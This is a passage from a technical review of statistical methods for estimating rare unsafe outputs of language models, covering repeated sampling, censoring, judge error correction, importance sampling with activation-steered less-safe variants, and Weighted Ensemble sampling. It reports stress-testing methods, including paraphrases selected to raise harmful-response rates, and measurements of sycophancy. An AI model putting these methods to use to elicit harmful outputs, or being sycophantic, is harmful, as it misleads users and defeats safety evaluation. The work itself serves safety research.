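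These results qualify Broadwater's (2026) claim, in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk of failure. Across about 225 prompts and four models, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failure in three responses. A small sample undercounts the prompts that can fail, but it does not bias the estimate of the failure rate. If p is 0.01, three responses give an estimate of zero in 97% of tests and at least one third in the other 3%, which average to 0.01.

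The same point casts doubt on part of Broadwater's evidence from his 90-prompt study. The study's safety score gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for one that fails to refuse clearly, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. With three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3n E4B scored 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. In that larger test, 80.5% of Gemma's responses were safe and 14.1% earned half a point, giving a score of 0.876. Drawing more responses per prompt should not lower the expected score from 0.978 to 0.876, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the labelling. The gap between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful responses counted, 11 times as often when unclear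 refusals counted too, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent responses were also included.

Broadwater also reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This is plausible for failure rates of several per cent, but a prompt with a p of 0.001 gives 50 safe responses in a row 95% of the time, so an estimate may settle at zero even though the prompt sometimes fails.

### Prompts that have not failed yet

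A prompt is censored when sampling stops before any unsafe response appears. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, where a patient may leave a trial before the event being studied occurs. For each prompt, Davidov and colleagues record the smaller of T, the number of responses sampled up to and including the first unsafe one, and the sampling limit C. For a censored prompt, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than C.

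The 100 risky prompts in the example above show how to use such records. Suppose the evaluator knows that they all have the same p and wants to estimate it. A prompt that first fails at response T contributes (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ × p to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of p. A censored prompt contributes (1 − p)ᶜ. The product is largest when

p = number of failures / total number of responses drawn

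With ten responses per prompt, this is about 1/1,000, the correct value. Discarding the censored prompts would leave one prompt that failed within its first ten responses, and the estimate would be around 0.18. Treating ten as the actual waiting time of the censored prompts would give about 0.1.

Setting p to zero for every censored prompt also misleads a predictor trained to recognise risky prompts from their wording. Suppose there are 100 prompts in the risky group and the predictor can identify them perfectly. If the training data label 99 of them safe and one risky, it will learn that such a prompt has a 1% chance of being risky, when the correct answer is 100%. Davidov and colleagues warn that a classifier fitted naively to censored data can miss the underlying risk in this way. If the evaluator also sampled some topics more heavily than others, the predictor would rate those topics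 as riskier merely because their prompts had more chances to fail.

Training on individual responses avoids the false label, because ten safe responses then count as ten observations that favour a low p, without implying that p is zero. The predictor can also learn from other prompts, because a censored prompt may resemble ones that produced unsafe responses.

### Choosing which prompts to sample again

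Broadwater and Broadwater used this idea to decide which prompts to sample further. They turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and 35 that describe its text, such as its length, punctuation and readability. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict whether a single response would be unsafe. Each of a prompt's five responses in the short run was a separate training example, so a prompt that failed once supplied one unsafe example and four safe ones.

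They split the prompts into five groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other four, so that no prompt's score depended on its own results. They kept prompts with the same benchmark intent in the same group. They then discarded every prompt that had already failed, ranked the rest by score and checked how many of the top 10% had failed in the 150-response run.

For Qwen, 201 of the 493 top-ranked prompts had failed, or 40.8%, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that were clean in the short run. The top 10% therefore contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, rather than the 10% expected from a random choice. For Gemma, the top 10% contained 18.7%. Following up only Qwen's 493 prompts would take about 74,000 responses, while all 4,923 would take about 738,000.

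Much of this gain is available without training a model. With Qwen, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed yielded 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the trained predictor. Ranking by length, longest first, helped with Gemma but did worse than chance with Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. They also tried the ranking on StrongREJECT, but it had too few hidden failures for a useful comparison. With a basic safety instruction in place, only two of the 309 clean prompts failed later, and one of them was in the top 10%.

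About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10% of the ranking, so a low rank is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Because the ranking selects risky prompts, the failure rate among them is not an estimate of the average unsafe rate. All the prompts came from one benchmark, and how well a ranking learned from them would work on a service's real traffic is unknown.

### What three responses can establish

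Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, far fewer than 150 or 3 million, because he was measuring something different, how often a small sample gives the same label as a larger one. For each harmful prompt, he took the most common label among 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B as correct, then checked how often a smaller sample matched it. One response matched 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten matched 97.8%. These figures combine four temperatures. At temperature 0 one response matched 98.7% of the time, while at temperature 1 three matched 94.8%, so Larsen also advises more samples at higher temperatures. The smaller samples came from the same 20 responses that set the correct label, so agreement is somewhat higher than it would be with fresh responses.

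Three responses are thus often enough to show what a model usually does with a prompt, but too few to reliably show what it does occasionally. If a model refuses 19 times out of 20 and complies once, refusal will be the most common label among any three of those responses, and the test will count as a success. But the model complies about 5% of the time, and a fresh sample of three would contain no compliant response in 86% of tests.

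The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in 3 responses, in the 150 that Broadwater and Broadwater sampled, and in the 10,000 that Angell and colleagues sampled.

| p(x) | 3 responses | 150 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 63% |
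| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 1.0% |

Larsen also estimates how long an attacker who keeps resending a prompt would have to wait for a fully compliant response. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one such response, the median expected wait was two attempts. Because the estimate excludes combinations with no fully compliant response in 20, the longest expected wait it can produce is 20 attempts, and it almost entirely misses prompts that get a fully compliant response once in 1,000 attempts.

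### Adding a prior

The rule of three treats every value of p as equally open before the test. An evaluator who has reason to think that some values are more likely can express this as a prior distribution and update it with the results. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. A clean test of n responses multiplies this by (1 − p)ⁿ, giving

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹

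The posterior is another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b and a mean of a/(a + b + n). Unlike a confidence bound, it gives the probability that p is below a chosen value. The table shows the results for three priors after the same 10,000 clean responses.

| Prior | Mean of p before | Mean of p after | 95% upper limit after | Probability that p is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
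| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 1% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00019 | 11% |
| a = 1, b = 999,999 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 0.000003 | 64% |

With a and b both 1, every value of p is equally likely at the start, and the upper limit is almost exactly 3/n. The prior with a and b both 0.5, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Both are meant to be neutral, but the probabilities they give that p is below one in a million differ by a factor of 11. The optimistic prior in the last row gives 64%, but it gave 63% before the test, so that figure comes almost entirely from the prior and not from the 10,000 responses.

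The AIRBench results provide a check on such priors. After five clean responses to a prompt, the uniform prior (a = b = 1) implies a 96% chance of at least one failure in the next 150 responses, and the prior with a = b = 0.5 implies 82%. The actual share of prompts with such a failure was 16.0% for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma. These supposedly neutral priors were far too pessimistic because most of the prompts produce failures very rarely or never.

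An evaluator can instead estimate the prior from the other prompts in the test. For Qwen, a beta distribution with a = 0.044 and b = 0.55 matches both the average unsafe rate and the share of failing prompts in the five-response run. It predicts that 14% of the clean prompts will fail in the next 150 responses, close to the actual 16.0%. The same method predicts about 2% for Gemma, well below the actual 3.8%, so the beta distribution seems to undercount Gemma's rarely failing prompts. A prior fitted to AIRBench would also predict poorly for ordinary requests, because the mix of prompts is very different.

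If all the responses are safe, drawing more of them does not remove this dependence on the prior. After a long clean test, the mean of p is roughly a/n, so an evaluator who starts with a = 1 gets an estimate about 23 times as high as one who starts with a = 0.044. Observed failures reduce the disagreement. After k failures, the mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), so with ten failures in a long test the two estimates differ by only about 10%.

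## Labelling errors when unsafe outputs are rare

The calculations so far treated every label as correct. But when unsafe outputs are rare, nearly every response that a good judge flags can turn out to be safe.

Suppose the true average unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000. The judge catches 90% of unsafe responses, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses, which is its false-positive rate. In 10 million responses, an evaluator should expect roughly these counts:

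| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The judge labels 99.9% of all responses correctly, but fewer than 1% of the responses it flags are unsafe. It flags about 1 in 1,000 responses, and this raw rate is 100 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a program that labelled every response safe would be 99.999% accurate.

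Missed failures have much less effect on the raw rate. If the judge caught only half of the unsafe responses, it would flag 10,050 responses instead of 10,090. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day how often users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest adjusts the instructions to its language-model judge to minimise false positives, subject to a limit on how much sensitivity it gives up, because a judge can miss at most all of the violations, while its false alarms can outnumber them many times over.

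Published false-positive rates are often far above 1 in 1,000. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language-model judges on conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%. The rates might be lower on ordinary traffic, but even 3% is 3,000 times the true rate in the example.

### Correcting the raw rate

Let μ be the true average unsafe rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The expected raw rate q has two parts, the unsafe responses that the judge catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

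q = sμ + f(1 − μ)

Solving for μ gives

μ = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. With the numbers above,

μ = (0.00100899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00001

The correction recovers the true rate only because f is known exactly. The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If f were 0.00099, just 1% lower, the same raw rate would imply 2.1 unsafe responses per 100,000. If f were 0.00101, the estimate would be negative.

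In practice, the evaluator must estimate f from a calibration set of responses labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose the set contains 10,000 safe responses and the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for f then runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per 10,000. The lower end gives a corrected rate of 59 per 100,000, which is 59 times the true rate. The upper end gives a negative rate, so the evaluator also cannot rule out that the model never fails.

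A calibration set without errors doesn't solve the problem. If the judge raised no false alarms on 1,000 safe responses, f could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is more than the whole raw rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles error-free records by modelling the judge's error rates with beta distributions, so the judge's sensitivity remains uncertain even if it missed nothing in calibration.

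Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate, where a hat marks an estimated value:

Var(μ̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + μ² Var(ŝ) + (1 − μ)² Var(f̂)] / (s − f)²

When μ is tiny, uncertainty about sensitivity has almost no effect in the formula, while uncertainty about f counts almost in full. In the example, people would have to check about 50 million safe responses to bring the standard error down to half the true rate, even with unlimited judge labels. If they instead labelled 50 million random responses and ignored the judge, the standard error would be only 4.5% of the true rate.

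*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, as it is for a weak judge. The judge here is strong by this standard, with s − f almost 0.9, but it is still useless for measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The correction works better when failures are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine it with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration labels narrow the interval to a width of 0.1. That width may be acceptable for a benchmark score, but it is 10,000 times the rate in the example here.

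They also propose a way to divide the calibration labels between safe and unsafe responses, starting from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. If f is 1 in 1,000, a pilot with ten safe responses would contain no false alarms 99% of the time, so it would give almost no guidance. The variance formula implies that the best division for the example is about 10,500 safe responses for every unsafe one.

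### Newer statistical methods

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with a version called PPI++:

μ̂ = unsafe share in the calibration set + λ × (share flagged in the test set − share flagged in the calibration set)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. False alarms raise both flagged shares equally on average, so they cancel. But with the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.009, and even unlimited judge labels would reduce the variance by only 0.8% relative to human labels alone. Because so few flags correspond to real failures, the flagged share contains almost no information about the unsafe rate.

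The two methods also rest on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the calibration set has a different mix of responses from the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the proportion of unsafe responses to differ between the two sets, provided that s and f stay the same, which is doubtful if the calibration set contains only risky questions. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark for safety judges, measures the false-positive rate on safe answers to risky questions and cautions that this is not the rate for harmless questions. Dobi and colleagues recommend sampling the calibration responses the same way as the test responses.

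Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together. They use the human labels to restrict each error rate to a plausible range, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. Their method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

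But a calibration set with no unsafe responses contains no information about sensitivity. The paper's default range, a 75% interval from a uniform prior, would then run from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the 90% sensitivity in the example.

An evaluator may only need to know whether the unsafe rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the judge's errors, turning a limit of L on the true rate into a limit of f + (s − f)L on the raw rate. A limit of 1 in 100,000 becomes 0.001009, while a model that never produces unsafe outputs has an expected raw rate of 0.001000. Even if s and f were known exactly, distinguishing these two rates at 95% confidence would take about 33 million responses, and the model with no unsafe outputs would still fail the test half the time. With a judge that made no mistakes, 300,000 responses would be enough if none were unsafe.

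### How much judges disagree

Two October 2026 papers show how much judges can disagree. Nguyen and colleagues scored their 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests with the keyword check and language-model judge described earlier, and also with a trained classifier. The table shows the share of requests for which each method labelled at least one response a success, meaning that it got past the model's safeguards.

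| Scoring method | What counted as a success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions | A combined score above 0.5 | 50% |

The classifier was trained on pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Keyword matching counted a success if at least one response contained no refusal phrase, whereas the classifier assessed only the response chosen by a separate scoring model. The gap between 100% and 50% therefore reflects both how success was defined and how responses were selected. In an informal manual review, the share was about 42%, closest to the Qwen3 judge's result, but the review's criteria were subjective.

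Scores of this kind magnify false positives, because one wrong flag is enough to count a request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent attempts each, and 63% after 100.

The results of Angell and colleagues are even more sensitive to false alarms, because they are based on 10,000 responses per request. The judge flagged at least one response for 74% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 7,400 responses could account for all of these. But the same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, their rate on Olmo's responses could not have been much above 1 in 50,000. The judge therefore seems to flag ordinary refusals very rarely, though it may make more mistakes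 on Llama's responses if more of them are ambiguous.

Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a person. One of the authors scored 200 responses to AIRBench prompts, 100 from each of the two models they tested, without seeing the judge's labels. The published results imply these counts:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 73 | 17 |
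| Judge: safe | 23 | 87 |

The judge and the person agreed on 160 of the 200 responses, or 80.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.598. Two raters who flagged responses at random, but as often as these two did, would agree 50.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.800 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502). The judge had labelled all 17 false positives "non-refusal", meaning that the model didn't refuse a harmful task clearly enough. The person agreed with the judge on all 12 responses it had labelled "harmful".

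These counts give a false-positive rate of 17/104, or 16%. That rate cannot apply to the main experiment, where the judge flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses in the five-response run. Putting the validation results into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives Gemma an unsafe rate of −26%. An evaluator could instead use the table's shares of flagged and unflagged responses that the person found unsafe, 81% and 21%, which would give an unsafe rate of 21%. Neither figure is credible. The judge had flagged 45% of the validation sample, so the sample was not a simple random draw from the main runs, and its error rates do not apply to them.

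Broadwater and Broadwater also compared this judge with a StrongREJECT judge on Qwen's responses under a basic safety instruction. The two agreed on 98.8% of responses, but kappa was only 0.387, because nearly all the responses were safe and chance alone would have produced about 98% agreement.

### What the label means

A judge that applies its rule consistently may still measure something other than the harm an evaluator cares about. In their time-to-unsafe experiments, for example, Davidov and colleagues use Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and count a score of 0.5 or more as unsafe. A toxicity score works for insults and threats, but polite instructions for committing fraud could score low, and a news report that quotes a slur could score high.

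The StrongREJECT instructions ask a different question, namely how much a response helps with a forbidden request. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal and rates its convincingness and specificity from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. For any other response,

score = (convincingness + specificity − 2) / 8

Researchers set different thresholds for failure on this scale. Broadwater and Broadwater counted any score above 0, Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, and Angell and colleagues, who used a fine-tuned judge, required at least 0.75. A vague answer rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, so only Broadwater and Broadwater would count it. Their failure rates on StrongREJECT are therefore not comparable with those of Angell and colleagues.

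The instructions tell the judge to treat a response with no useful specific information as a refusal. This excludes many answers that only appear to comply, such as the incoherent text full of words from the request that Nguyen and colleagues found among their keyword successes. But the instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher score when unsure, which favours false positives. These are a minor problem when a third of responses are harmful, but become a serious one when the rate is one in 100,000.

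A high score doesn't show that the information is correct or that someone could use it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that usefulness is also the wrong test for harassment, where the text itself may do the harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports a separate rate for unsafe responses of medium or high actionability, so that vague violations don't hide the serious ones.

### Labelling in practice

An evaluator should write the labelling rule before collecting responses and include the cases most likely to cause disagreement, such as partial answers, quotations and incoherent text. Training the people who apply the rule may also help. In an earlier study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the judge and the human annotator agreed on 74.1% of responses. In a later study, after the annotator trained on the AIRBench rubric, they agreed on 79.0% by a comparable calculation, although differences between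 the studies may explain part of the gain.

The evaluator should then set the judge's threshold using separate data, because someone who adjusts it after seeing the flagged responses can raise or lower the measured unsafe rate at will. The best threshold depends on whether people will check the flags. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The judge would flag about 160 of the 10 million responses, 60 of them unsafe, and the raw rate would be only 1.6 times the true rate. But if people can review 10,090 responses, the looser threshold is better because it finds 90 unsafe responses instead of 60.

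Reviewing all the flagged responses removes most false alarms, but reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, the 100 false confirmations would outnumber the 90 real failures. Two reviewers with that error rate would both wrongly confirm only about one false alarm if their errors were independent, but reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on borderline responses. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three people matched expert labels better than a single reviewer did. Reviewers should also see some unflagged responses, without knowing which were flagged, so that they do not simply follow the judge.

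The unflagged responses are harder to check because, in the example, only ten of nearly 10 million are unsafe. If people check a random 10,000 of them and find no failures, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged responses could still be unsafe, or about 3,000 in total. Leaving aside the random variation in the 90 confirmed failures, the evaluator could say only that the overall rate is between 0.9 and about 31 per 100,000. Showing that the judge missed no more than ten failures would take about 3 million human checks.

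Sampling suspicious responses more heavily can help, as long as the evaluator weights each sampled response by the inverse of its chance of selection. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues used risk scores from other safety models to choose content for labelling, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, relying too heavily on the scores made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than relying on them moderately, because a few items with large weights dominated the estimate. The scores should come from a different model than the judge, since the missed failures are the ones the judge considered safe.

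Another option is to measure the judge's sensitivity on responses already known to be unsafe. If it catches 90% of them, 90 confirmed failures suggest a total of 100. This assumes that the known unsafe responses resemble those the model produces in use. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught about a fifth of the types of failure that occurred. If a judge caught a fifth of all failures, 90 confirmed failures would suggest a total of 450. When a judge flags nothing in n responses, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is 3/n divided by the sensitivity, or 15/n for a judge that catches a fifth of failures. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the absence of flags doesn't give an upper bound on the unsafe rate.

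## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Direct sampling takes millions of responses to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Several newer methods are designed to need only thousands. Most of them make unsafe responses more common and then correct the estimate for that change. These methods depend on the judge as much as direct sampling does, so the calculations below assume its labels are correct.

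### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that produces unsafe responses more often than the original. Each response then receives a weight that undoes the change. Let P(y | x) be the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the proposal's. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y unsafe and 0 otherwise. The unsafe probability is a sum over all responses:

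p(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y | x) changes nothing, so

p(x) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × h(y)

The ratio in brackets is the weight, w(y). The right-hand side is the average of w(y)h(y) over responses from the proposal, which the evaluator can estimate by drawing n of them:

p̂ = [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(yₙ)h(yₙ)] / n

An unsafe response with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a thousand under the proposal counts as 0.001 of a failure. Each term has an expected value of p(x), so the estimate is unbiased for any number of responses.

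The estimate converges to p(x) only if the proposal can produce every unsafe response that the original can. If half of the original's unsafe probability belongs to replies that open with a warning, and the proposal never opens with one, the estimate converges to half of p(x) as the evaluator draws more responses. The evaluator can't detect this error from the sample. The probabilities must also be computed under the decoding settings being tested. For example, if a service uses top-p decoding, a response containing a token that top-p discards has a weight of zero.

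As an ideal case, suppose p(x) is 0.0001, the proposal is unsafe 30% of the time and every unsafe response has the same weight, which must be 0.0001/0.3. The estimate then varies only with the number of sampled responses that are unsafe. With 500 responses, its standard error relative to p(x) is √(0.7 / (0.3 × 500)), or about 7%, compared with about 450% for direct sampling. Direct sampling would need about 2.1 million responses to reach 7%, or about 4,300 times as many.

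Real weights are uneven. Let a be the unsafe share of the proposal's responses, and c the standard deviation of the unsafe responses' weights divided by their mean. The squared relative error is

[(1 + c²)/a − 1] / n

In the ideal case, c is zero. But the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose unsafe responses are 200 tokens long and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 2.8. If that logarithm is normally distributed, c² is about 3,000, and importance sampling is no better than direct sampling at this p(x). With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, importance sampling would need about 420 times fewer responses than direct sampling.

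Uneven weights also make most estimates too low. In the example with 0.2, half of p(x) comes from high-weight responses that make up only about one in 430 of the proposal's unsafe responses. A run with 150 unsafe responses has a 70% chance of containing none of these, and its estimate will then average about half of p(x). A run that does contain one may greatly overestimate p(x). The average over many runs is still correct, but an evaluator usually has only one run.

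### A less safe variant of the same model

The best proposal would produce only unsafe responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal p(x), so a single response would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this distribution efficiently, so Angell and colleagues approximate it with a less safe variant of the model under test. They create this variant by adjusting the model's internal activations as it generates text, without retraining it. A stronger adjustment produces more unsafe responses but moves the variant further from the original and makes the weights more uneven.

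They bring the proposal back towards the original in two ways. One is to mix the models' probabilities at every token:

(1 − m) × variant's probability + m × original's probability

Any m above zero ensures that the proposal can produce everything the original model can. It also limits each token's ratio to at most 1/m. These limits multiply across tokens, so they do little to limit the weight of a whole response. With m = 0.1, the limit after 100 tokens is 10¹⁰⁰.

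The other approach is to let the proposal write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. The later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits models whose first few tokens largely determine whether they refuse. In the 200-token example, switching after ten tokens would raise the saving from nothing to about 2,500-fold if 30% of the responses were still unsafe. The original model may return to a refusal after the switch, which would lower that share.

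To choose the adjustment strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They generate responses under many randomly chosen settings and keep the unsafe ones, each with its importance weight. For every candidate setting, they then calculate

− Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log Q(yᵢ | x)

and select the setting with the lowest total. This favours proposals that give high probability to the unsafe responses the original is most likely to produce. Testing another setting requires no new responses, only a calculation of how probable the existing ones would be under it. Angell and colleagues made the choice on 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and used the same proposal for all 313, so it may have suited some requests poorly.

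They drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 direct samples. For all five models, importance sampling approached the 10,000-sample estimates with fewer samples than direct sampling needed, and the two estimates nearly matched for most requests. In a separate comparison using 500 samples, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error for every model than proposals with other adjustment strengths.

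The reported saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the ideal 4,300, probably partly because the weights are uneven. With p(x) at 0.0001 and 30% of the proposal's responses unsafe, a 20-fold saving would mean that the weights' standard deviation was about 12 times their mean. The design of the test also matters, because 10 and 20 are the ratios of 10,000 direct samples to 1,000 and 500 proposal samples. At this p(x), 10,000 direct samples produce one failure on average, which gives their estimate a relative error of 100%, so the comparison couldn't have detected a much larger saving.

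Angell and colleagues also left out every request without a failure in 10,000 direct samples, which was 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Their estimates extend far below the range they could check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². This could mean that Phi-4 almost never answers the request harmfully, or that the proposal missed the harmful answers it is most likely to give.

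Angell and colleagues also checked the estimates by using them to find risky wordings. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each request, selected the one with the highest estimated risk and sampled responses to it directly. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 responses each, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the selected paraphrases for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. High estimates therefore identify risky prompts, but direct sampling can also find prompts that fail within 100 responses.

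Angell and colleagues also tested prompts that do not ask for anything harmful. They used 20 leading questions to measure sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 to measure hallucination (inventing facts). One hallucination question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait, and a response counted as showing the trait if both scores were at least 50. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. The questions were chosen to produce the traits often enough to measure directly, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on ordinary prompts.

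The method extends in principle to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, though Angell and colleagues have not tested it on either. In these cases, the weight must include every token the model generates, including its intermediate reasoning. Longer texts make the weights more uneven unless the two models differ only in a small part of the text.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues avoid a second model altogether. In October 2026 they adapted Weighted Ensemble sampling, a method from simulations of molecules, to language models. All the text comes from the original model, but the evaluator copies promising partial replies and drops some of the others:

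1. Start N empty replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend every reply by a few tokens, sampling from the original model.
3. Sort the partial replies into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending up unsafe.
4. Decide how many replies each group should have. Draw that many from the group with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
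5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the unsafe ones.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After ten tokens, 96 have begun to refuse, with a total weight of 0.96, and the other four have a total weight of 0.04. The evaluator assigns 50 replies to each group, so each refusing reply now has a weight of 0.0192 and each non-refusing reply 0.0008. If refusals never turn unsafe and 5% of the other replies do, then on average 2.5 of the 50 non-refusing replies end up unsafe. This gives an estimate of 2.5 × 0.0008 = 0.002, which matches the correct value of 0.04 × 0.05.

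Without the copying, the four non-refusing replies would all end safely 81% of the time. The copying lowers the chance of seeing no unsafe reply to 8%. If the model opens without a refusal 4% of the time on average, the 100 replies give about the same precision as 700 direct samples.

Copying does not bias the estimate. A partial reply with weight u, in a group with total weight W and k places, receives k × u/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/k, so the copies' expected total weight is still u. This is true however the evaluator forms the groups, although bad groups can make the estimate less precise than direct sampling.

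The method can only copy what the original model has already produced. If one reply in 10,000 opens without a refusal, a sample of 100 replies will usually contain none, and the evaluator will have nothing promising to copy. The method is therefore hard to use on models that settle on a refusal within a few tokens, unless some earlier difference between the replies predicts which will fail. Importance sampling can produce the unusual openings directly.

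Liu and colleagues group partial replies by the model's internal representation of the text at first, then by the judge's score once there is enough text to score. Their first experiment measured how often TinyStories-33M, a very small story-writing model, wrote a toxic continuation of a story about a girl and a mysterious cabinet. About a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 12.4 per million. They then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The table gives the results per million responses. The last column shows how many direct samples would match the precision of one sample from the method, so a value below 1 means that direct sampling is better.

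| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Direct samples matched by one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, internal representation then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.5 |

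Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a learned function to steer partial replies towards the event. The last two values in the right-hand column follow from the same formula, though Liu and colleagues did not report them. The first row is the best of the three combined versions in the paper's main comparison. The other two matched 2.02 and 1.01 direct samples, a gain of about twofold at most.

The mean estimates are less informative than they look, because even for the best version the mean of 40 runs varies by chance by about a quarter of the true probability, and the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories. The importance-sampling mean of 16.7 is also compatible with the reference. Importance sampling's effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate, averaged 747 and did not indicate that the estimates varied between runs by three times the true probability. It is calculated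 only from the weights in the sample, so it cannot detect large weights that the sample missed.

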